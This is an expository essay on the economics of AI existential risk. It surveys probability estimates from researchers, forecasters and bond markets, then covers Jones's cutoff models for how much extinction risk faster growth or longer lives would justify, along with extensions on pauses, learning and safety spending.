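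Estimates of α for wars are around 0.4 to 0.5. Suppose that a war killing at least 1,000 people starts every two years, and that α is 0.4. About one such war in 580 would then be large enough to kill 8 billion people, or one every 1,200 years, which is close to Stern's 0.1% a year. If α is 0.5, there would be one every 5,700 years. We can't tell from the data which figure is right, because the calculation extends the curve to a war about a hundred times as deadly as the Second World War, the deadliest on record, which killed about 3% of the world's population.

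The curve may also change shape for the largest disasters. To kill everyone, a disaster would have to reach people in every environment where they live. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* argues that extinction is fairly unlikely even after a catastrophe that kills 99.99% of people, since about 800,000 would remain. Hanson, by contrast, argues that a large disruption can reduce productivity by more than its direct damage would suggest, and that if people differ little in their ability to cope, a slightly larger disaster could kill them all.

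Economists have no such curve to extend for an AI takeover. AI systems have caused accidents, but a takeover would not simply be a bigger accident of the same kind, in the way that a large earthquake is a bigger version of a small one.

### Asking researchers and forecasters

The remaining source for a probability is opinion. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the 2023 survey behind the 5% figure in the debate about the Dallas chart, and about 15% of the AI researchers they invited took part. They worded the question differently for different groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the main wording, which asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of 1,321 answers was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

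In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a longer exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They spent months making forecasts, debating them in teams and trying to change each other's minds. For the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive.

| Group | Outcome | Median probability |
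|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, no date | 5% |
| Other AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| Other AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.4% |
| Experts on AI, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |

The survey answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the probability of extinction by that route can't be higher than the total, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. The wording of a question can evidently affect the answers as much as respondents' opinions do. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance also varied with the wording, from 37.8% to 51.4%, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

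A modeller also has to choose between the median and the mean of researchers' estimates. The expected value of the future falls in proportion to a one-off risk, so a planner who trusts every researcher equally should use the mean, which is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates ranging from below 0.01% (the AI scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Some of these estimates are for extinction and others are for a permanent loss of control.

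The survey wording has the same ambiguity. To use the 5% in a model, an economist has to split it between extinction, which sets the population (N) to zero, and disempowerment, which might not, but the survey gives no basis for the split.

Newer polls have settled little. Before a public debate at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5% on a similar question, which also specified that AI development would continue unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk* notes that people who attend a debate about extinction are not typical. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the researchers' question, five times each. The models learned from text that people wrote, including text about these surveys, so their answers mostly reflect human opinion.

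The time period matters as much as the probability. A 5% chance over a century implies a hazard of about 0.05% a year, but over a decade it implies about 0.5%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some recent estimates from people inside the AI companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, which implies a hazard of at least 1% a year. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but named no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, which implies a hazard of 40% a year, about 800 times the rate implied by 5% over a century.

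### Why nobody can score these forecasts

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose outcomes were later known. A common scoring method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and over hundreds of questions they identify people for whom events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

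Human extinction is a single question, and forecasts of it can be scored only if humanity survives. If humanity is still here in 2100, a forecaster who said 0.4% will score better than one who said 3%, and one who said zero will score better than both. Rewarding accuracy would therefore push all forecasters towards zero, whatever they believed. The tournament's organisers partly avoided this by rewarding participants for predicting each other's answers, but that measures knowledge of other people's opinions.

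Survival wouldn't show who was right either. Suppose someone thinks the superforecasters' 0.4% and the experts' 3% are equally likely to be correct. If humanity reaches 2100, the odds become 50.7 to 49.3 in the superforecasters' favor.

The organisers could still check shorter-term forecasts. The superforecasters had given AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This suggests the superforecasters underestimated AI's abilities, but it does not directly show that they underestimated the risk of extinction, which also depends on what capable systems would do. Across all the short-term questions, neither group was clearly more accurate, and participants who worried more about extinction did no better or worse than those who worried less.

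### Why boom and doom both raise interest rates

Investors bet money on the future, so some economists have tried to infer a probability from the prices they pay. The most useful price is the real interest rate, the return on a safe loan after inflation.

Suppose an investor lends one unit of consumption for a year at a real rate r. Giving it up costs c₀^(−γ) in welfare, where c₀ is consumption today and γ is risk aversion. A year later the investor receives e^r units, each worth c₁^(−γ). But the investor discounts that welfare by e^(−ρ) for time and by e^(−δ) for the chance of not being alive to enjoy it. People keep lending or borrowing until a little more of either would make no difference to them, which means that

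c₀^(−γ) = e^(r − ρ − δ) × c₁^(−γ).

If consumption grows at rate g, then c₁ = c₀e^g. The c₀ terms cancel and leave

r = ρ + δ + γg.

People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that wealth now, so they borrow more or save less. People who expect to die have little reason to save. Both push the interest rate up. With ρ at 1% and γ at 2, the formula gives:

| What investors expect | Calculation | Real interest rate |
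|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no risk | 1 + 0 + 2 × 2 | 5% |
| 10% growth, no risk | 1 + 0 + 2 × 10 | 21% |
| 2% growth, 3% yearly risk of extinction | 1 + 3 + 2 × 2 | 8% |
| 10% growth, 3% yearly risk of extinction | 1 + 3 + 2 × 10 | 24% |

A rate of 8% could also come from growth of 3.5% and no risk, so a high rate can't show whether investors expect AI to make people richer or to kill them. A low rate is more informative because it seems to count against both expectations.

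In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that long-term real interest rates should rise considerably if people expect AI either to raise world growth above 30% a year or to cause extinction. As evidence for the effect of growth, they showed that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap and the countries' economies move together, so the charts contain fewer independent observations than data points. They found a similar link using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. Earlier economists, who mostly used short-term rates or rougher measures of expected inflation, had found a weak or even negative link.

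In the online post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. Either investors were right that such AI was unlikely within that time, or it would come much sooner than they expected. Anyone who believed the second could in principle profit by betting that rates would rise.

### Where rates stand now

Real rates have risen a good deal since then. The yields on TIPS, US Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation, measure them directly. The ten-year yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, put the thirty-year yield at 3.19% in late November. An auction of ten-year TIPS that month had a yield of 2.903%, the highest at any such auction since 2002. At the auction a year earlier, the yield was 1.843%, according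 to Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand* (2025).

These yields are far below 21%, so investors as a group do not expect 10% growth. The same yields can imply no risk of extinction or a considerable one, depending on ρ and γ, whose values economists have disputed for a century. With ρ at 1% and γ at 2, the formula predicts 5% for an ordinary economy, well above the actual rate even before adding anything for AI. With γ at 1, it predicts 3%, which already accounts for the whole yield without any extinction risk. If ρ is also zero, it predicts 2%, and a hazard of 0.9% a year could explain the rest.

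The change in the yield over the year seems more promising, because ρ and γ presumably stayed the same. The yield rose by 1.06 percentage points. Under the formula, it would have risen by 1.05 points if investors had gone from ignoring extinction to accepting Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance within a decade.

That match is almost certainly a coincidence. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports more ordinary explanations from investors and analysts for the rise in yields. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August to pay for AI, twice as much as in all of 2025, and the US government was running a deficit of around 6% of GDP. Investors also expected central banks to raise rates, and growth was fairly strong. In October, yields fell on a day of bad inflation news, which would normally raise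 them. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributes this to doubts about whether data centres would earn enough to cover their costs.

Even so, the test can rule out only extreme expectations. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years would be an appalling risk, yet it would affect the ten-year rate no more than a year of heavy borrowing would. If investors believed there was a 70% chance of extinction within three years, three-year real rates would be above 40%.

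### Bond yields around new AI models

Economists can avoid some of these problems by looking at short periods around news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

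Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and changed little around the 13 where it moved later. To check whether this was chance, they repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates, which rarely produced falls as large as those around the 17 releases. The result for all 30 releases is less certain. Once they allow for having tested many kinds of bond, it passes the test over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not over a window of 30 days.

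The direction is the opposite of what the formula predicts for either a boom or a doom. If the formula is taken literally and γ is 2, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters. The second number is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by γ. Over 30 releases, the yearly chance would have fallen by a total of 2.93 points, which would mean that investors had thought it was at least that high before ChatGPT came out. Andrews and Farboodi regard these magnitudes as surprisingly large and the model's assumptions as implausible.

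They also tested whether beliefs about extinction alone could explain the fall. Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in the chance of extinction should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio did change for long-term bonds, so investors must also have revised their views about futures in which people survive.

Their explanation may lie in who owns the assets. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which AI automates most work and the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports that growth in this model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The g in the formula is the growth that bond buyers expect in their own consumption, so with ρ at 1% and γ at 2, the rate is zero if they expect to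 consume 0.5% less each year, however fast GDP grows. Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), is also reasonable but predicts that interest rates will rise before the technology arrives if people compete for wealth that will later give them control of AI labour.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that investors may still expect faster growth. Faster growth would bring in more tax and make government debt safer, which would lower its yield. Andrews and Farboodi looked for a sign of this in the price of insurance against a US default and found no clear pattern. Another puzzle, reported in Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), is that yields fell around the release of models that companies keep to themselves but rose around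 the release of models that anyone can download.

### Disasters with survivors, and shares as insurance

In Barro's model, people who fear a disaster they would survive save more, which pushes the interest rate down. A yearly chance λ of losing a share b of consumption lowers the rate by λ[(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1], where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. With λ at 3%, b at one half and γ at 2, the rate falls by 9 percentage points, from an ordinary 5% to −4%. The same 3% chance of extinction would instead raise it to 8%, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to use the money.

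Investors who feared an AI takeover might well consider both extinction and a halving of consumption possible. If they thought extinction three times as likely as the halving, the two effects would cancel and interest rates would not change. This assumes that the bonds still pay after a takeover. If the AI systems ignored human debts, the bonds would pay survivors nothing, and rates would rise as they do for extinction.

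Share prices are even harder to interpret. Investors might pay a lot for shares in AI companies because they expect large profits, or because they fear losing their income to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper generated by AI, describes a model in which investors buy the shares as insurance. If AI took over most work, they would lose much of their income, but their shares would become extremely valuable at the same time. This insurance works only if investors survive and the companies still honour their shares, so it offers no protection against extinction.

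### No bet on extinction pays out

Prediction market prices can't reveal the probability of human extinction. When a contract that pays $1 if an event happens sells for 5 cents, traders roughly agree that the event has a 5% chance. But a contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worth nothing however likely extinction is, because nobody would be alive to spend the dollar. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives is worth exactly as much as a safe bond that matures on the same date, whatever the risk of extinction, because money is useful only in the futures where both pay.

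In theory, interest rates avoid this problem because they reflect the choice between spending now and spending later. An investor who expects extinction can gain by borrowing money and spending it beforehand. In practice, lenders limit borrowing, and few fund managers could justify spending their clients' money this way. A trader can also bet that rates will rise, but this pays only if other investors become worried early enough for the trader to spend the winnings. A few well-informed pessimists may therefore have little effect on prices.

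There is not much evidence that shared fear moves rates either. Rietz's critics noted that real rates did not follow the danger of nuclear war, although some of that danger was of a war with survivors, which should lower rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes the prediction that a boom would raise rates, because economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, an extra dollar could be worth more to people in the future even though they are richer, which would give people a reason to save now.

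Many bond investors may not be thinking about the loss of control over AI. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in AI development, the trade publication GlobalCapital told its readers in *If you thought AI was frightening* that inflation and government debt were more pressing worries.

### Deciding without a trusted number

A modeller who has no reliable probability can use break-even analysis, which calculates how high the probability would have to be to change the decision. For example, a safety measure might cost the United States $100 billion. At $10 million a life, the lives of 343 million Americans are worth about $3.4 quadrillion, so the measure is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 34,000, or 0.003 percentage points. Counting other countries or people not yet born would make the required reduction smaller.

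If the superforecasters' 0.4% is right, the measure has to remove about 1/130 of the risk. If the researchers' mean of 16.2% is right, it has to remove only about 1/5,500. The argument then shifts from how likely extinction is to whether the measure works, which engineers and policy analysts may be better able to judge. But break-even analysis can't settle a decision that depends on whether the risk is above or below, say, 1%, because the superforecasters' estimate is below that and the experts' is above it.

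A second approach is to use a range of values. Averaging the probabilities gives the right expected value for a one-off risk, but not for a hazard rate. Suppose the hazard rate δ is equally likely to be zero or 1% a year, and ρ is 1%. A steady future is worth 100 years of present welfare in the first case and 50 in the second, for an average of 75. Putting the average hazard rate of 0.5% into the formula gives 67. Modellers should therefore average the results rather than the inputs, whether they use two cases or thousands drawn at random by a computer. Breaking an AI catastrophe into a chain of steps can also show where people disagree, though every step still needs a probability.

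Averaging requires a weight for each case. When people can't agree on weights either, economists call the situation ambiguity, and they have several decision rules for it. Suppose the future is worth 100 units, and p is somewhere between 0.4% and 16%. Without a safety measure, the expected value of the future is between 84 and 99.6 units. A measure that removes the risk completely but uses up 2 units leaves 98 for certain.

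The most cautious rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, which is the measure, since 98 is more than 84. Another rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning how much worse an option turns out than the best choice would have been. Adopting the measure loses 1.6 units if p is really 0.4%, while refusing it loses 14 if p is really 16%, so this rule also favours the measure. So does giving the two ends of the range equal weight, since the future without the measure is then worth 91.8, which is less than 98.

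If the measure costs 10 units, the rules give different answers. Paying for it leaves 90 units, which is still more than the 84 left in the worst case without it, so the measure passes the worst-case rule. It fails the regret rule, because paying when p is low wastes 9.6 units, while refusing when p is high loses only 6. It also fails under equal weighting.

The cautious rule also gives whoever sets the top of the range great influence over the decision. If the modeller includes Yampolskiy's 99.9%, someone who follows the rule would give up almost the whole value of the future to remove the risk. The measure may also be dangerous itself. For critics who think it could lead to a permanent dictatorship that would reduce the outcome by 20 units, its worst case at the lower price falls from 98 to 78, and the cautious choice is to refuse it.

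## Deciding whether faster growth is worth a risk of extinction

Economists can apply break-even analysis to AI itself as well as to safety measures. If AI could make people much richer but might also kill everyone, they can calculate how high the risk would have to be before society should refuse it. Jones did this with two small models in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The models first appeared in the 2023 working paper on the value of a year of life, and some of the numbers changed before publication.

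Both models assume AI raises growth to 10% a year. That is generous, because electricity, semiconductors and the internet did not raise growth above 2%, as Jones noted in a talk summarised by Markus Academy (2023). Jones also thinks the benefits and the danger probably go together, since an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is the kind most likely to threaten human survival.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

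In the first model, society decides how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption at the rate g and carries a hazard of δ. After T years, consumption is c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). To keep the calculation simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that consumption then stays at c for ever. The planner chooses T to maximise

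e^(−δT) × N u(c₀e^(gT))/ρ.

Running the AI a little longer puts the whole of u(c) at risk, at a cost of δu(c). It also adds gc to consumption, which is worth gcu′(c). The planner should stop when the cost equals the gain. Dividing both by u′(c)c gives

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Population (N) and time preference (ρ) have dropped out, because they multiply the gains and the losses equally. A planner who cares about the distant future therefore makes the same choice as an impatient one.

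With g at 10% and δ at 1%, society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Today it is worth about six. With today's consumption set to 1:

- If γ = 1, v is 6 + log c. It reaches 10 when log c = 4, so consumption has to rise 55-fold. At 10% a year that takes 40 years, and the total chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.
- If γ = 2, v is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c = 11/7, a rise of 57%. That takes 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction.
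- If γ = 3, v is 6.5c² − 0.5, and the answer is 2.4 years, a 27% rise and a 2% chance of extinction.

If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never start the AI, whichever of the three values γ takes. Never starting it becomes the best choice once the hazard exceeds one sixth of the growth rate, or about 1.7%. Jones describes the hazards of 1% and 2% as "completely made up", and nobody could measure the difference between them. Yet with γ = 1, that difference determines whether society should run the AI for 40 years or never start it.

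The gamble with γ = 1 is also less attractive than the 55-fold rise in consumption suggests. Yearly utility rises from 6 to 10, but only with a probability of 67%, so expected utility rises from 6 to 6.7. If life at 55 times today's consumption had a yearly utility below 9 instead of 10, the gamble would be worse than having no AI. The estimate of 10 comes from extending a curve fitted to the choices of people on ordinary incomes.

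With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the results are stranger when the AI is safer. At a hazard of 0.5% a year, the planner would run the AI for 140 years, until people consumed about 1.2 million times as much as today, and would accept a total extinction risk of 50%. As the yearly hazard approaches zero, the total risk the planner accepts rises towards 63%. These results are a reason to distrust γ = 1 for very large gains, even though it fits some of the evidence on the value of life better than γ = 2 does.

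People with different incomes would also accept different amounts of risk. With γ = 2 and a hazard of 1%, everyone would want to stop once their own consumption reached about $63,000 a year. If AI raised all incomes at the same rate, someone living on $20,000 would want to run it for 11 years and accept an 11% risk of extinction, while someone living on $80,000 would never start. Extinction would kill both, so they can't each have their own policy. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

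### The largest one-off risk worth taking

In the second model, society either adopts AI for good or never does, and adoption carries a single risk, p, that everyone dies at once. Jones solves for the cutoff, p*, the highest risk at which adoption is still worthwhile, so he doesn't need a made-up hazard like the one in the first model.

In this model consumption grows over time, and the population changes at the birth rate, b, minus the death rate, m. Future welfare therefore counts at an effective discount rate of R = ρ − b + m. With γ = 2 and today's consumption at 1, yearly utility is 7 − 1/c, and the planner's total per person alive today is

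W = 7/R − 1/(R + g).

Jones sets ρ − b at 1% and m at 1%, so R is 2%. Without AI, growth is 2%, and W is 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, W is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. Adoption is worthwhile if (1 − p) × 341.7 is more than 325, so the cutoff p* is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If AI brought infinite consumption immediately, W would be 350, and the cutoff would rise only to 7.1%.

Now suppose that AI also halves the death rate to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. R falls to 1.5%. W becomes 458 with 10% growth and 467 with infinite consumption, so the cutoffs jump to 29% and 30%. The working paper gives these results for three values of γ:

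| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or lower, utility has no upper limit, so any risk of extinction short of certainty is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1.

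### Why longer lives count for so much

With γ = 2, the ceiling on utility limits the gain from more goods but not from more years of life. Ordinary growth would also supply much of the gain from goods anyway. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%, the cutoff would still be about 26%, so longer lives account for nearly all of the 29%.

Jones also says longer life and extinction are "in the same units", because his planner doesn't mind whether people die together or separately. Anyone who thinks dying together is worse would need a lower cutoff.

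The table also applies to people who don't care about future generations, because the same formula describes a selfish person with no descendants who discounts the future at 1% a year and has a 1% chance of dying each year. Most adults face a higher death rate over their remaining lives, so they have more to gain. For someone who can expect to live another 20 years, halving the death rate would by itself justify an extinction risk of about 42%, if yearly utility stayed constant.

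But a selfish person is a poor guide to what people want. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* measures the stakes in years of healthy life, and one reader objected that such calculations leave out much of what people care about, such as their children's happiness or the world not ending. This is a strong objection to using the 29% as a measure of public consent. A parent who would accept a risky operation for a longer life might well refuse if it put their children at the same risk, even if the children also stood to live longer.

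The cutoff also depends on the assumption that AI would cure diseases and that nothing safer would. If medicine without AI would achieve the same gains 30 years later, adopting AI only brings them forward by 30 years. If a narrower and safer AI could do the medical research, the high cutoffs are no reason to adopt the dangerous one.

### Caring more about the future

If AI only makes people richer, a planner who cares more about the future will accept less risk of extinction. When Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, which gives later people far more weight, R falls from 2% to 0.55%. With γ = 2, the cutoff for infinite consumption drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as R does. Ordinary growth would eventually make people nearly as well off as AI could, so AI's advantage is temporary, while extinction would destroy the whole future.

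If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 91%. R is then 0.05% with AI and 0.55% without it, so the future with AI is about eleven times as valuable. Because the death rate falls permanently and the birth rate stays the same, the population grows half a percentage point faster every year. A planner who hardly discounts the future gives the extra people great weight.

Jones tested whether the result depends on endless population growth. Suppose that the same number of people are born each year, everyone lives for a fixed span, and the planner doesn't discount at all. Doubling the lifespan then doubles the number of people alive at any time, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 50%, which is well below 91% but still very high. This assumes that births continue at the old rate when people live longer. If limited land or other resources kept the population constant, doubling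 the lifespan would mean halving births, and a planner who counts years of life would gain nothing from longer lives.

The published version avoids the 91% result. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) summarizes that version's cutoff for extinction risk as 2% or less for 10% growth when γ is 2 or 3, and about 25% if AI also halves the death rate, even with no discounting of later generations. The cutoff for γ = 2 is therefore less than half the working paper's 4.9%, while the value of longer lives has changed much less.

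*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024), an online summary and extension of the model, shows why the 25% is stable. The revised model uses one discount rate for each person's own future and another for later generations. If people discount their own lives at 1% and face a 1% death rate, a life is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of present welfare. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or 66.7 years, and 1 − 50/66.7 is 25%. The same number of people are born either way, so the weight on later generations cancels out.

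### What if AI also changes the birth rate?

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), points out that it is odd to assume AI could double lifespans and make everyone infinitely rich without changing birth rates. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the accepted risk in harsimony's version is 52%, compared with 30% in the original. As population growth approaches the discount rate ρ, the total value of the future grows without limit and the accepted risk approaches 100%.

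To prevent this, harsimony made the planner place less value on each additional person as the population grows. Using the logarithm of the population lowers the accepted risk to 36%. Using a function with a ceiling, like the one for consumption, lowers it to 8%.

The logarithmic version is flawed because its answer depends on the unit in which the modeller counts people. With γ = 2, ρ = 3%, infinite consumption and the same rise in population growth, the cutoff is about 10% if today's population is counted as 8 billion individuals, and 19% if it is counted as 8 units of a billion. Harsimony set the starting population to 1 on the grounds that adding a constant to utility changes nothing, but it does change the answer when extinction is possible. The version with a ceiling has a different problem, which is that AI's effect on births no longer matters. With today's population, the accepted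 risk stays at 8% however fast the population grows afterwards.

Harsimony's concern about repeated decisions is more serious and also applies to Jones's model. The cutoff applies to a society that takes the risk once. A society that accepted a 30% risk at each of five new generations of AI would have only a 17% chance of surviving all five. The cutoff should also fall with each gamble, because people who were already richer and living longer would have less to gain and more to lose.

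### Growth without AI, and the option to pause

Jones's first model has growth only while the AI is running. Houlden added ordinary growth of 2% a year and spread the risk over time. With γ just above 1, AI growth of 10% and a hazard of 1%, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15.

With γ = 1 and ρ = 4%, for example, the planner should now stop when v reaches 7.5 instead of 10. Of this 2.5 reduction, 2 comes from AI adding only 8 percentage points to growth instead of 10, and 0.5 comes from extinction destroying a future in which people would have grown richer anyway. With γ = 2, the same calculation implies that the planner should not start the AI at all. The change matters less if AI raises growth to 30% a year, because the 2% growth without AI is then small by comparison.

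Houlden then let society pause AI for six months to make it safer, assuming AI growth of 30% and a starting hazard of 1%. The pause cut the hazard by 5% or 10% of its level. In Houlden's calculations, the pause raised the value of the future by up to 3.27%, but only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the hazard fell by 10%. In the other cases, it did slight harm because it delayed growth.

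The next step was to find the best length of pause, assuming each year of waiting lowered the hazard by 10% or 20%. The original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years in some cases with low γ, but none with high γ. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had mistakenly stopped at a local optimum, a pause length that is better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not necessarily better than much longer ones. The corrected code found worthwhile pauses that were missing from the original table.

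If γ = 2, ρ = 2% and the hazard falls by 10% for each year of waiting, a society that starts at once runs the AI for 2.4 years at a total extinction risk of 2.4%. A 20-year pause lowers the hazard to 0.14% a year. Society can then run the AI for 7.7 years at a total risk of 1.0%, and the value of the future is about 0.9% higher than with no pause. Even a one-year pause is slightly better than none in this case, so Houlden's results for six months may also need rechecking.

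All of this depends on the hazard falling during the pause. Houlden notes that waiting alone is unlikely to make AI safer and a pause would have to come with investment in safety research. Jones likewise suggests that society might delay AI until the risk can't be reduced any further, and only then apply his cutoffs.

### Waiting to find out whether the danger is real

A pause can also be useful without making AI safer, if people learn during it how dangerous AI is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI is harmless and a 10% chance that it would certainly kill everyone. With γ = 2, this risk is above the 4.9% cutoff for 10% growth, so a planner who has to decide now should refuse AI for ever. But if ten years of research would reveal the truth, the planner should wait and then adopt AI if it is harmless. In the units of the second model, refusing for ever is worth 325, adopting now 307.5,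 and waiting 335.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built a fuller model of this kind. The economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one. The new one grows faster but may bring a disaster, which here means that it turns out to have very harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, rather than that humanity goes extinct. After a disaster, each sector already using the new technology has some chance of being unable to switch back. The sectors that can't switch back suffer damage in proportion to the technology's power.

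In the main example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. If no disaster occurs, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The planner therefore adopts the new technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and adds the others as the chance of disaster falls. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

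A technology that grows faster should spread more slowly, because the damage it could do grows too. With a discount rate of 4%, a yearly loss that starts at $1 and grows by 2.6% a year forever is equivalent to losing $71 today. If it grows by 3.8%, it is equivalent to losing $500. The benefits also grow, but society can delay adoption and still get most of them, whereas a sector that can't switch back suffers the damage permanently. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than its output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

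Private firms would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in high-risk sectors before low-risk ones. Social media companies, for example, could make money from disinformation that harms democracy. A tax at the same rate for every sector would slow adoption but couldn't correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest adding a rule that lets low-risk sectors choose freely but makes high-risk ones wait until a set date.

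Acemoglu and Lensman's planner is neutral towards risk, whereas Jones's results depend heavily on γ. Their model also requires growth rates below the discount rate, so it can't handle growth of 10% a year without a much higher discount rate. And they assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. This is reasonable for misuse that shows up early and on a small scale. If the danger is an AI takeover that could happen only once AI systems were very capable and widely used, years without a disaster from weaker systems would be much less reassuring. Acemoglu and Lensman mention that people might learn by using the technology, which could justify trying it in a few sectors first, but this helps only if a failure in one sector leaves the others intact.

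## Deciding how much to spend on lowering the risk

In Jones's two models of the AI dilemma, society can only accept or refuse the risk of extinction. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much people should pay to make it less dangerous.

### The Covid comparison

Jones starts from the sacrifice Americans made during Covid-19. The disease killed around 0.3% of the population, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on work, travel and shopping. Many AI researchers put the risk from AI well above 0.3%, so a similar sacrifice to reduce it might be reasonable.

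A better guide than the 4% is the most that people should have been willing to give up to avoid the deaths, because nobody arrived at the 4% by weighing costs against benefits, and Jones doesn't claim it was the right amount. In *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) put this maximum at 28% of one year's consumption if the virus would otherwise kill 0.44% of people, and 41% if it would kill 0.81%. The sacrifice grows by 46% while the death rate grows by 84%, because each further cut in consumption hurts more.

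Both figures are the price of avoiding every death, whether or not any policy could achieve that. During the pandemic, governments could see within weeks whether infections were falling, but spending on AI safety might go on for a decade without any comparable sign that it was working.

### What one more dollar of safety is worth

Suppose each person has an income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c. The one-off risk of extinction, p, falls as x rises. Moving a dollar from consumption to safety costs u′(c) in welfare and lowers the risk by −p′(x). If surviving is worth F in future welfare, people should keep spending until

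u′(c) = −p′(x) × F.

Dividing both sides by u′(c) and multiplying by x/c turns this into

x/c = e × p × L.

Here e is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. L is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The ratio of spending to consumption should equal effectiveness times risk times the value of life.

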